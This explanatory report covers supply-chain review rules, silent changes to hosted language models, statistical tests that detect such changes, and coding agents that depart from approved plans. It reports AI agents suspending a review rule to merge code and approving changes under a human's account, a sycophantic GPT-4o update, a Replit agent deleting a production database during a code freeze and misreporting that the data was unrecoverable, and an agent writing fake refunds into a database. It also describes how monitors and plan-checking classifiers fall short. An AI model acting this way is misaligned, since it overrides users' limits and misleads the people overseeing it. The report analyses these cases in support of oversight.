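SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a security framework from the Open Source Security Foundation. SLSA's *Source*, part of version 1.2, sets out four levels of assurance about how a project changes its code:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record how each revision came about |
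| 3 | Enforce the organization's own rules on chosen branches and tags |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

Level 4 addresses stale approvals by requiring two people to agree to the final revision. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Any change the author makes during the review must also be reviewed. Approval applies to one context, such as a particular branch, so moving reviewed code to another branch normally requires another review. Well-understood automatic steps, such as creating a release branch, are an exception.

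SLSA also requires projects to prevent tags from being moved or deleted, which rules out what happened to tj-actions/changed-files. It doesn't count labels that are meant to move, such as `latest`, as tags. SLSA considers a rule continuously enforced only while the rule stays on. Bashi AI's agents suspended the review rule to merge a pull request and then restored it, so any claim of continuous enforcement would have had to start again from a later revision.

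Level 4 allows a permanent exception for a *trusted robot*, such as a bot that updates dependencies, if no one person can influence its identity or code. In the tj-actions attack, the malicious commit carried the Renovate bot's name, but Renovate hadn't written it. Anyone can enter another author's name in a Git commit, so a project that exempts a bot has to verify which account pushed the commit.

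A coding agent can't be one of the two trusted people, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. GitHub's records don't always show whether a human decided to approve a change. For 71 of the 263 merges at Bashi AI that had a current approval, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

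According to Manji, GitHub has also let its Copilot reviewer give approvals that count toward a project's requirement since September 2026. A team that dismisses approvals when the code changes could therefore have one agent push a late fix and another renew the approval. When GitHub's own coding agent does the work, the person who requested it can't give a required approval, so someone else has to review it. Manji proposes giving every agent its own account and requiring approval from a list of code owners that contains only people. Agents could still review and comment, but a person would have to approve the final commit. Bashi AI had not yet tried this when the study ended.

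## Models that change behind the same name

Customers of a hosted language model can't check for changes by comparing commits, as code reviewers can. Suppose a company tests a model in March and approves it for answering customer emails. The company's software keeps requesting the model by the same name, but nobody there can see which files, settings and programs produce the answers.

### The layers under a name

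A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Retraining changes them, and this is what people usually suspect when a model starts behaving differently. But a provider can leave the weights alone and still change the answers:

| Layer | What can change | Does a fixed set of weights prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrains the model or substitutes another | Yes |
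| Numerical precision | The provider stores the weights with fewer bits to save money, called *quantization* | Only if the provider also fixes the precision |
| System prompt | The application's standing instructions to the model | No |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that block some requests or answers | No |
| Routing | Which servers handle a request | No |
| Serving software | The programs that turn the weights into text | No |
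| Default settings | For example, how long the model reasons before it answers | No, but the customer can often set them explicitly |

A provider that names a model snapshot is mainly committing to keep the weights fixed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) observes that providers typically offer these fixed versions, and that customers take them as a sign of consistency but have no practical way to check. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had become worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changes and that every server runs the same file with the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). A snapshot can guarantee that the file stays the same, but whether every server runs the same software depends on how the company runs its service at the time. By August 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds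 of hardware that each needed different optimizations.

A specific version name can also come to point to a different model. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that they detected the switch from outside the company and then found it in the company's public changelog. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have received the new model's answers under the old name.

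A customer who wants stability should request a snapshot, write out the settings that matter and watch for retirement notices. The provider still controls precision, filters, routing and serving software.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-4o worked as an alias. OpenAI released five major updates under it in the model's first year, mostly to adjust its personality and helpfulness. It began rolling out another on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

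OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people who selected GPT-4o had used the old model, the new one, the new one with a revised prompt, and the old one again.

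OpenAI didn't publish the share of traffic that the update reached. It probably reached many people, because the rollout was complete and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. It also didn't announce the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle updates too, and to let behavior problems block a launch.

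### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's case involved no intended change to the model at all. As InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts, three separate faults overlapped:

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent requests to servers configured for a different length of input | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
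| Misconfigured servers made errors while generating text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug disrupted the selection of likely next words | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Claude, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%. Two companies that had approved the same model could therefore have had very different experiences depending on where they bought it.

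Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. They began complaining in early August, but the company had trouble telling their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The September 9 entry in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. That entry lists two bugs and the postmortem eight days later lists three, so even the company needed time to work out what had changed.

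Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints. These faults all arose in the systems around the model, so pinning the model would not have protected a customer from any of them.

### Cases from 2026

Complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 had a similar pattern, but this time the changes were in the application. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three decisions:

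- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a dialog box. It reversed the decision on April 7, after users objected.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. The fix came on April 10.
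- On April 16, it added length limits to the system prompt. It removed them on April 20, after one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for two models.

The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). A company's approval of Opus 4.6 for its own software therefore remained sound, but an approval of Claude Code running Opus 4.6 covered a product that had changed three times in six weeks.

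Anthropic's first evaluations did not reproduce the problems, and the company again found them through user reports. By then some users had canceled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026), which also quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

A customer may know little about an incident while it is in progress. On October 27, 2026, a later OpenAI notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), listed three affected parts of the API and said only that the company was investigating. "Degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow responses or errors as well as worse answers, so a customer couldn't tell from the notice whether to stop relying on the model's output.

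All of these were mistakes or ordinary product decisions. The closest thing to sabotage involves Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users received a Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

### Detection as a statistical problem

An unchanged model's answers vary too much to compare by hash, and much of that variation is deliberate. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, but some variation remains because the other requests a server processes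 in the same batch slightly alter the arithmetic, and successive requests may reach different hardware.

A test therefore compares a stored reference sample with new answers, as ProbeID does for tools, and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. A false alarm occurs when the test reports a change in an unchanged model, and a miss occurs when it fails to detect a real change. Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a change reduces false alarms but increases misses. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a given change.

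The customer has to collect the reference sample from a closed model at approval, because no one outside the company can query the old version after the company replaces it. If the model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its weights, the customer can produce a reference sample at any time.

Cost has limited this kind of monitoring. One public project ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since developed cheaper tests:

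| Test | Access needed | Requests in a typical check | Smallest change it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text of the answers | 250 | 42 steps of further training, more than half the time |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text of the answers and a local copy of the model | 100 | Quantization to 4 bits, in some models |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 10 | One step of further training |
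| Border-input tracking (B3IT) | First token of the answers | 15 | One step of further training |

The figures in the last column come from different experiments with different models, so they give only a rough ranking.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers to each. To compare two answers to the same prompt, their test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then averages these counts within each sample and between the samples:

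distance = (agreement within reference) + (agreement within new sample) − 2 × (agreement between the two)

If both samples come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. To decide whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the test can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled samples are at least as far apart as the original ones.

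With false alarms held to 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or *watermarked* (made to add a hidden statistical pattern to their text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model. All of them offered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights at either common precision. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that could change the answers. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Models with the same name therefore behaved differently at different companies, but the results don't show that any endpoint had changed over time. The researchers disclosed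 that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and said they had not shared the work with the company before publication.

### Comparing with a local copy

A dishonest provider could recognize repeated test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to look like ordinary traffic. The test sends the provider 100 real user questions, once each, and runs each question 100 times on a local copy of the genuine model.

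The local copy lists possible tokens from most to least likely and scores every answer by how far down the list its tokens tend to fall. The test then ranks the provider's answer by score against the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, the provider's answers should be equally likely to land at any rank, so too many near the top, middle or bottom indicates a different model.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted requests, from none to all, because a provider might send only some requests to a substitute. The average ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models. Against 8-bit versions, it was 0.05 for two models, no better than the false-alarm rate, and 0.13 for the third. Hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

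On commercial services, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. It flagged Gemma 2 9B in only 31% of trials at the first provider, below the researchers' threshold for a significant difference. Customers can't use the test on closed models such as GPT or Claude because it requires a local copy of the model.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens with the answer, usually as logarithms. These contain much more information than the one token in the output. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability test sends the letter "x", requests one token, and repeats this ten times for each sample. It averages the log probability of each candidate token and measures how far the averages have moved.

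The researchers compared methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking had an accuracy of 0.915. Model equality testing had 0.670, lower than its earlier results might suggest, because many of the alterations were tiny. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, sending the one-letter prompt every hour costs about $0.14 a year, while sending the 25 longer prompts every hour costs $146.

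Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a dated snapshot of GPT-4o that they followed from June to December 2025. They flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so the count probably leaves out many small changes. They also had no official record to check it against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

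Only 23% of the accessible endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter.

### Border inputs

B3IT gets similar sensitivity from the output text alone. It looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the output. At temperature zero, an unchanged model alternates between the two because of small variations in arithmetic. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then outputs only one of the tokens.

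B3IT finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. The software then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and sends each input three times at every later check. In controlled tests, it scored 0.87 out of 1 at detecting a single step of further training.

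The researchers also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including Together AI's redirect. Two of the other changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at different companies, shortly after Together AI redirected its own version of that model, so those companies may have made the same switch. The researchers chose the endpoints partly for their low prices, so the results may not hold for the most expensive models.

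### A worked example

A simplified version of B3IT shows how the choice of threshold affects errors. Suppose the approved model answers each of five border inputs with "yes" or "no", equally often. Each check sends every input three times. By chance alone, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

The monitor counts how many of the five inputs produced only one answer, and raises an alarm if the count reaches a threshold. Now suppose a real change makes the model settle on one answer for three of the inputs and leaves the other two as they were:

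| Inputs with only one answer needed for an alarm | False alarms per check | Chance of missing the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 94% |

None of these thresholds is good enough for frequent checks. Even the strictest would produce about nine false alarms a year if the monitor ran every hour, and it would miss most changes of this kind. If each input were sent ten times instead of three, an unchanged model would give the same answer all ten times to a particular input only about 0.2% of the time. A threshold of three would then almost never cause a false alarm and would still detect the change.

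Chauvin and colleagues used the average difference between the samples instead of a count, and in their daily monitoring they treated a change as real only if it lasted at least four days. Waiting removes most false alarms caused by chance, but a rule like that could have missed a change as short-lived as the GPT-4o update.

Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to detect. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 traffic, a check of 15 independent requests would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and one odd answer wouldn't have been enough to raise an alarm. At 16% of traffic, that chance would have been about 93%.

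### What a detected change means

None of these tests can show whether a model has become less safe. Zhu and colleagues trained models further on ordinary instructions and, separately, on harmful ones, and their test detected both changes. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from new serving software.

A change in behavior may not be a loss of ability, because a model can score worse by expressing the same answer differently. If it starts putting formatting marks around its code, for example, a test that runs the raw answer will fail even though the code is as good as before. This objection applies to benchmark comparisons generally, including an early study from 2023 in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks to see how its behavior was changing over time. The versions were openly different, so the study also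 wasn't evidence of silent changes under a fixed name.

Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored it, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials. Gao and colleagues also compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship, with differences in distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

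The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. A new safety filter that blocks questions about medication would leave the answer to "x" unchanged, so a monitor could report no change while a pharmacy's assistant stopped working. The monitor could also miss a loosened filter.

The customer therefore also needs a fixed set of tests, drawn from the work it approved the model for, to show whether a change matters for that work. Dana's employer might keep several hundred past emails with agreed standards for a good reply, some requests that the model should refuse, and some that sound alarming but that it should answer. The change detector is cheap enough to run every hour. The employer would run the fixed tests at approval, after any alarm, and on a regular schedule in case the detector misses something.

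Results should be kept separate by type of behavior, because an average can hide a problem. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that misaligned behavior was about as rare overall as in the previous model but had increased in some areas, including overly independent action when the model controls a computer. Anthropic didn't consider the increases serious enough to affect its release decision. A customer that uses the model to operate computers might still want to test that behavior before upgrading.

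Fixed tests have to be fairly large to detect small losses. Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks and an update lowers this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% false-alarm rate, a simple comparison needs about 2,900 tasks for each version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a set of 50 favorite prompts will catch only large failures. The tests also cover only what their designers thought to include, as OpenAI found with sycophancy.

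### The model a laboratory tests and the one it releases

The same gap can arise inside a laboratory before any customer uses the model. During training, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments. If the laboratory runs safety tests on one checkpoint and then continues training, it may release a later checkpoint that has not been through all of those tests.

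Developers publish test results for major models in reports called *system cards*. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes "iterative model evaluations" in its account of the release decision. Testing repeatedly during training gives developers earlier warning of problems, but it also produces results from different checkpoints under one product name. Here too, the name alone doesn't reliably link a result to the released model, unless the card identifies the checkpoint behind each result and the one the company released.

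Updates after launch can widen the gap between the model that was approved and the one in use. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that it describes its safety testing in system cards for major launches. Someone who relied on GPT-4o's original card in April 2025 would have been reading about an earlier model. OpenAI had also tested several of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that together they weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI rightly evaluated the combined model before release, but it did not include a test for sycophancy.

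Anthropic's 2026 account describes a version of this problem in the software around the model. Many employees were using a build of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public build. An internal experiment and an unrelated display change also made it harder to reproduce the bug that cleared the model's reasoning. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the exact public build, and that it will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) includes a user's objection that the system prompt had changed after the company published its benchmark results. Those results no longer described the product people were using, though they might still have been accurate for the model.

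A laboratory can solve much of this because it has files that its customers don't. It can store fingerprints of the tested weights, system prompt and serving configuration with the test results, and compare them with the version it is about to release. If they differ, it can repeat the tests most likely to affect the decision, regardless of what the law or company policy requires for that kind of change.

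Outside evaluators usually have to trust the laboratory that the model they assessed is the one it releases. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators who assess a model also assume the provider will keep serving the same one. An evaluator could check part of this independently by saving log probabilities or answers to border inputs during the assessment and comparing them with those from the public service after launch. A mismatch could come from a different system prompt or different hardware, but it would give the evaluator a specific reason to ask the laboratory what had changed.

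## Agents that depart from an approved plan

Software can compare two versions of a tool definition, two commits or, with more effort, two samples of a model's answers. A plan is harder to check because an agent can leave the text the user approved unchanged and still do something else.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop an app from creating two kinds of notification. The agent proposes to change the code, deploy it and write a small cleanup program for the developer to run later. The developer approves the plan. A few minutes later, the agent has run a command that deleted every record in the production database. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used this scenario in a survey of people who work with agents. A language model wrote the scenario from real complaints on Reddit, so it illustrates a kind of failure rather than a particular incident.

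### What accepting a plan changes

Many coding agents now have a *plan mode*, in which the agent reads the code, asks questions and writes a plan before it changes anything. GitHub (2026) added one to Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, in January. When the product became generally available in February, GitHub said that the user then approves the plan and watches Copilot execute it.

Technical restrictions on the agent apply mostly before the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code can't edit source files in plan mode until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Approval lifts the block and switches the session to another mode. The user can choose to review each edit or use auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. Neither mode limits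 the agent to the files or commands in the plan. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, but a request is usually much less specific than a plan.

Users can also approve a plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally switches Claude Code between modes, but at the approval prompt it accepts the plan.

Cursor's *Plan Mode* similarly lets the user edit the plan as a text file and then click a button to build it. In Snowflake's coding agent, Cortex Code, the build button adds the plan file to the model's context and starts the steps in order, as described in *Agent mode and Plan mode*. So the model reads the plan as it reads any other text, and may not follow it. In *Plan mode*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, one user asked for the session to stay in plan mode during the build because switching modes made planning and coding feel like separate workflows.

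OpenAI's Codex also has a plan mode, but the user limits what Codex can do through separate settings. The *Codex Manual* describes an approval setting, which determines when Codex must ask before running a command, and a sandbox setting, which determines what files it can reach. By default, the sandbox confines Codex to roughly the current project and turns off network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. These settings stay the same whether the accepted plan covers one file or fifty.

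Anthropic's and Cursor's descriptions of plan approval don't include a new approval when the plan changes during the work. A Claude Code user who wants a new plan has to switch back to plan mode. Cursor advises users who don't like the result to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again. On Replit, a service for building apps, users who have accepted a plan must also review and apply the changes made by background tasks, unless they have made that step automatic. This review can catch unplanned code, but it comes too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent.

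### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI, most of them focused on agents or coding. They used a language model to find cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user hadn't expected, and sorted these into 23 categories. The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. On a sample that people had also labeled, 95% of the model's labels were correct on average across the categories, but it missed about a third of the failures.

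The category closest to plan deviation is *execution deviation*, with 763 cases, or 11.5% of the total. Only ignored instructions and endless or idle running were more common. The category includes agents that departed from a plan they had proposed and the user had accepted, but also agents that skipped steps a user would expect even without a written plan. Fewer than 763 cases were therefore broken approvals, and the study doesn't report the exact number.

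These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. People rarely post about an agent that followed its plan. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered themselves, and the survey ranking had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Execution deviation belongs to a larger group, adherence failures, which also includes ignored instructions and bad plans. That group's share of complaints fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, as the researchers suggest. But the share of complaints about wasted time and money grew over the same period, which could have reduced the share of adherence failures even if their number stayed the same.

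Each survey participant read scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants rated two categories, bypassing security controls and exposing private information, as significantly more serious than the rest, and three as significantly less serious. Execution deviation was in neither group, but with only 14 to 17 raters per category, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

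Across all 23 categories, people generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. This is worrying for anyone who relies on users to catch deviations. Part of the pattern may reflect fear of the unfamiliar, since 178 of the 365 ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had not. Their view of how easy it is to notice may also be biased, because they could only report failures they had noticed.

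### A score for following the plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) directly measured a coding agent's compliance with its plan. They analyzed 21,120 *trajectories*, each the full record of one attempt to fix a real bug. The agent, SWE-agent, ran on four models and had a standard four-phase plan: navigation (find the relevant code), reproduction (write a test that shows the bug), patching (fix the code) and validation (test the fix).

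The researchers labeled each action with its phase and calculated three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

coverage = planned phases that appear ÷ planned phases

order = longest series of phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ planned phases

fidelity = planned phases ÷ (planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase that appear)

The overall score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

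Suppose an agent goes straight from navigation to patching and then stops. It has covered two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Those two are in the right order, but the order measure also divides by four, which gives 0.5 again. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. The score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

The formula gives these scores for four kinds of behavior:

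| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Navigation, then patching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Reproduction before navigation, then patching and validation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All four phases in order, plus one kind of unplanned action | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The last row shows why the score can't be used to decide whether an approval still holds. If the unplanned action were deleting a production database, the agent would still get 0.93, well above an agent that fixed the bug without writing a test. The score counts kinds of action without weighing their consequences. That makes sense for studying how models work through a bug, which is what Liu and colleagues designed it for, but a user who approved the plan would care mostly about the consequences.

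### Why agents leave the plan

How closely agents followed the plan depended heavily on the model. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added other work, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no work of its own, but it often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

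Training explains some of this. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still tended to go through the same four phases, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. When the researchers moved patching ahead of reproduction in the plan, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. If the same happens with plans that users have edited, a model could follow a step the user moved or added less reliably than one it would have taken anyway.

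Long tasks are another likely cause. The plan appears once at the start, and the model's context then fills with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning. The researchers tested this by inserting the plan again every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, while the others' compliance stayed about the same. The reminders may have helped mainly by keeping the agent on the task. The evidence that they also help an agent keep to an approved plan comes from one model.

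Models may also follow a plan more closely when they have memorized the test bugs from their training data. On a harder set of bugs that models were less likely to have seen, compliance was 13% lower on average, although this comparison used only 31 bugs.

When the researchers removed reproduction or validation from the standard plan, the agents generally fixed fewer bugs than they did with no plan. The effect varied by model. Removing validation made little difference to DeepSeek-V3, because it tended to skip that phase anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly, but partly because it began writing tool calls in the wrong format, which has little to do with the quality of the plan.

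All of these plans came from the system prompt, and no user had read or accepted them. They described in general terms how to fix any bug, whereas a plan that a user approves names particular files and changes. The four models were also far from today's strongest. Newer models may follow plans more closely, but people also give them longer tasks, which leave more room to depart from a plan. The study is good evidence that giving a model a plan doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, but it doesn't show how often current agents break plans that users have approved.

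### When a departure helps

Plans are written before the work is done, so some of them are wrong. For each of the four models, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed only when it had no plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues read, the standard plan told the model to reproduce the bug, but the model wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing its fix to satisfy that test. An agent that skipped the reproduction step would have done better. The researchers warn that a model may also have succeeded without the plan because it remembered the answer. They conclude that strict compliance with a plan is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

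Agents can also stick to a plan for too long, which aviation accident researchers call *plan continuation error*. Mittal and colleagues found 35 complaints about agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed, compared with 763 about execution deviation. Users may notice more easily that an agent changed course than that it should have, so these counts don't show that deviation is the bigger problem.

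A good result doesn't make up for a missing approval. Mittal and colleagues cite a study by Pochampally, An and Chen in which people often regretted handing over a task when the agent went beyond what they meant to authorize, even if they rated the result as successful. The user may also have chosen a plan for reasons the agent doesn't know about, such as a colleague working in the same files.

Separating the kinds of change resolves much of this disagreement. Suppose Tomas, the developer at the weather company, accepts a plan to add wind speed to the hourly forecast. Under the plan, the agent will find the forecast code, write a test, edit one file and run the tests.

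| What changes | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The agent edits a different function in the same file | Continue and mention it at the end |
| Scope | It also rewrites the login page | Stop and ask |
| Resources | It starts twenty more agents to help | Ask once the cost passes an agreed limit |
| Irreversible effect | It deletes old forecasts from the live database | Ask before acting, however small the change |

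Adapting the method is the most valuable kind of adaptation, and the user usually has the least reason to object to it. Changes to the other three affect what the user gave up or put at risk by approving the plan.

Changing the method isn't always harmless, though. If Tomas accepted the plan partly because it included tests, an agent that skips them removes one of his reasons for accepting it. A change of method can also change the effect. In another of Mittal and colleagues' scenarios, an agent issues refunds through a payment service until the company changes its access keys. The agent then writes the refunds straight into the company's database, so the records show refunds that customers never receive.

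A plan's format can make it easier to tell a change of method from work outside the approval. Salesforce's coding agent writes plans with separate sections for goals, non-goals, approach and tasks. A new approach to the same goal is probably a change of method, while work on a listed non-goal is clearly outside the approval.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent needed his permission to make any more changes. It still ran a command that deleted the app's production database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it.

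Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode for planning without changing code. Replit now has such a mode, where users approve the plan by selecting "Start building".

Strictly speaking, the agent broke a standing instruction, not a plan. But a freeze is about the simplest plan possible, since it contains no changes, and nobody could defend the deletion as a change of method. The incident is therefore a fair minimum test for the remedies.

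### How the remedies compare

*Reminders* are easy to add and seem to help agents finish their work, but they don't prevent the model from departing from the plan. Lemkin had already told the agent not to make changes, so another reminder might not have stopped it. During long tasks, agents also *compact* their context, replacing earlier messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this can remove a limit the user stated in conversation, and recommends a rule that blocks the action if the user needs a guarantee.

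*Step-by-step checks* have a person or a second model review each action before the agent takes it. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier blocks many destructive actions by default, including production migrations and the deletion of data stores that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying, the agent can't lift that restriction by deciding for itself that the review has happened. A check like this would probably have stopped the Replit deletion, provided the classifier recognized what the command would do. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

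A checker could also compare actions with the plan itself. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of model-based judges that review records of agents' runs, including one that checks whether the actions match the plan. Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had labeled in a set of research tasks, while a single general judge found 154. Because the judges reviewed records of finished runs, they could have explained a deletion but not prevented it.

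The judge for plan adherence also accepts steps from a revised plan. This makes sense for testing whether an agent is organized, but a revised plan is the wrong baseline for checking whether the agent did what was approved. If the agent adds deleting the database to its plan after approval and then deletes it, the judge would count the deletion as following the plan.

*Permissions derived from the plan* don't depend on the model's cooperation. When Tomas accepts his plan, the application could let the agent edit the forecast code and run tests, but give it no password for the live database. Claude Code already has a mode that refuses every action needing approval unless the user has allowed it in advance, and Anthropic's kit for building agents lets a developer supply a program that approves or denies tool calls. The documentation for these products doesn't describe a step that turns an accepted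 plan into such limits, so someone has to write them by hand.

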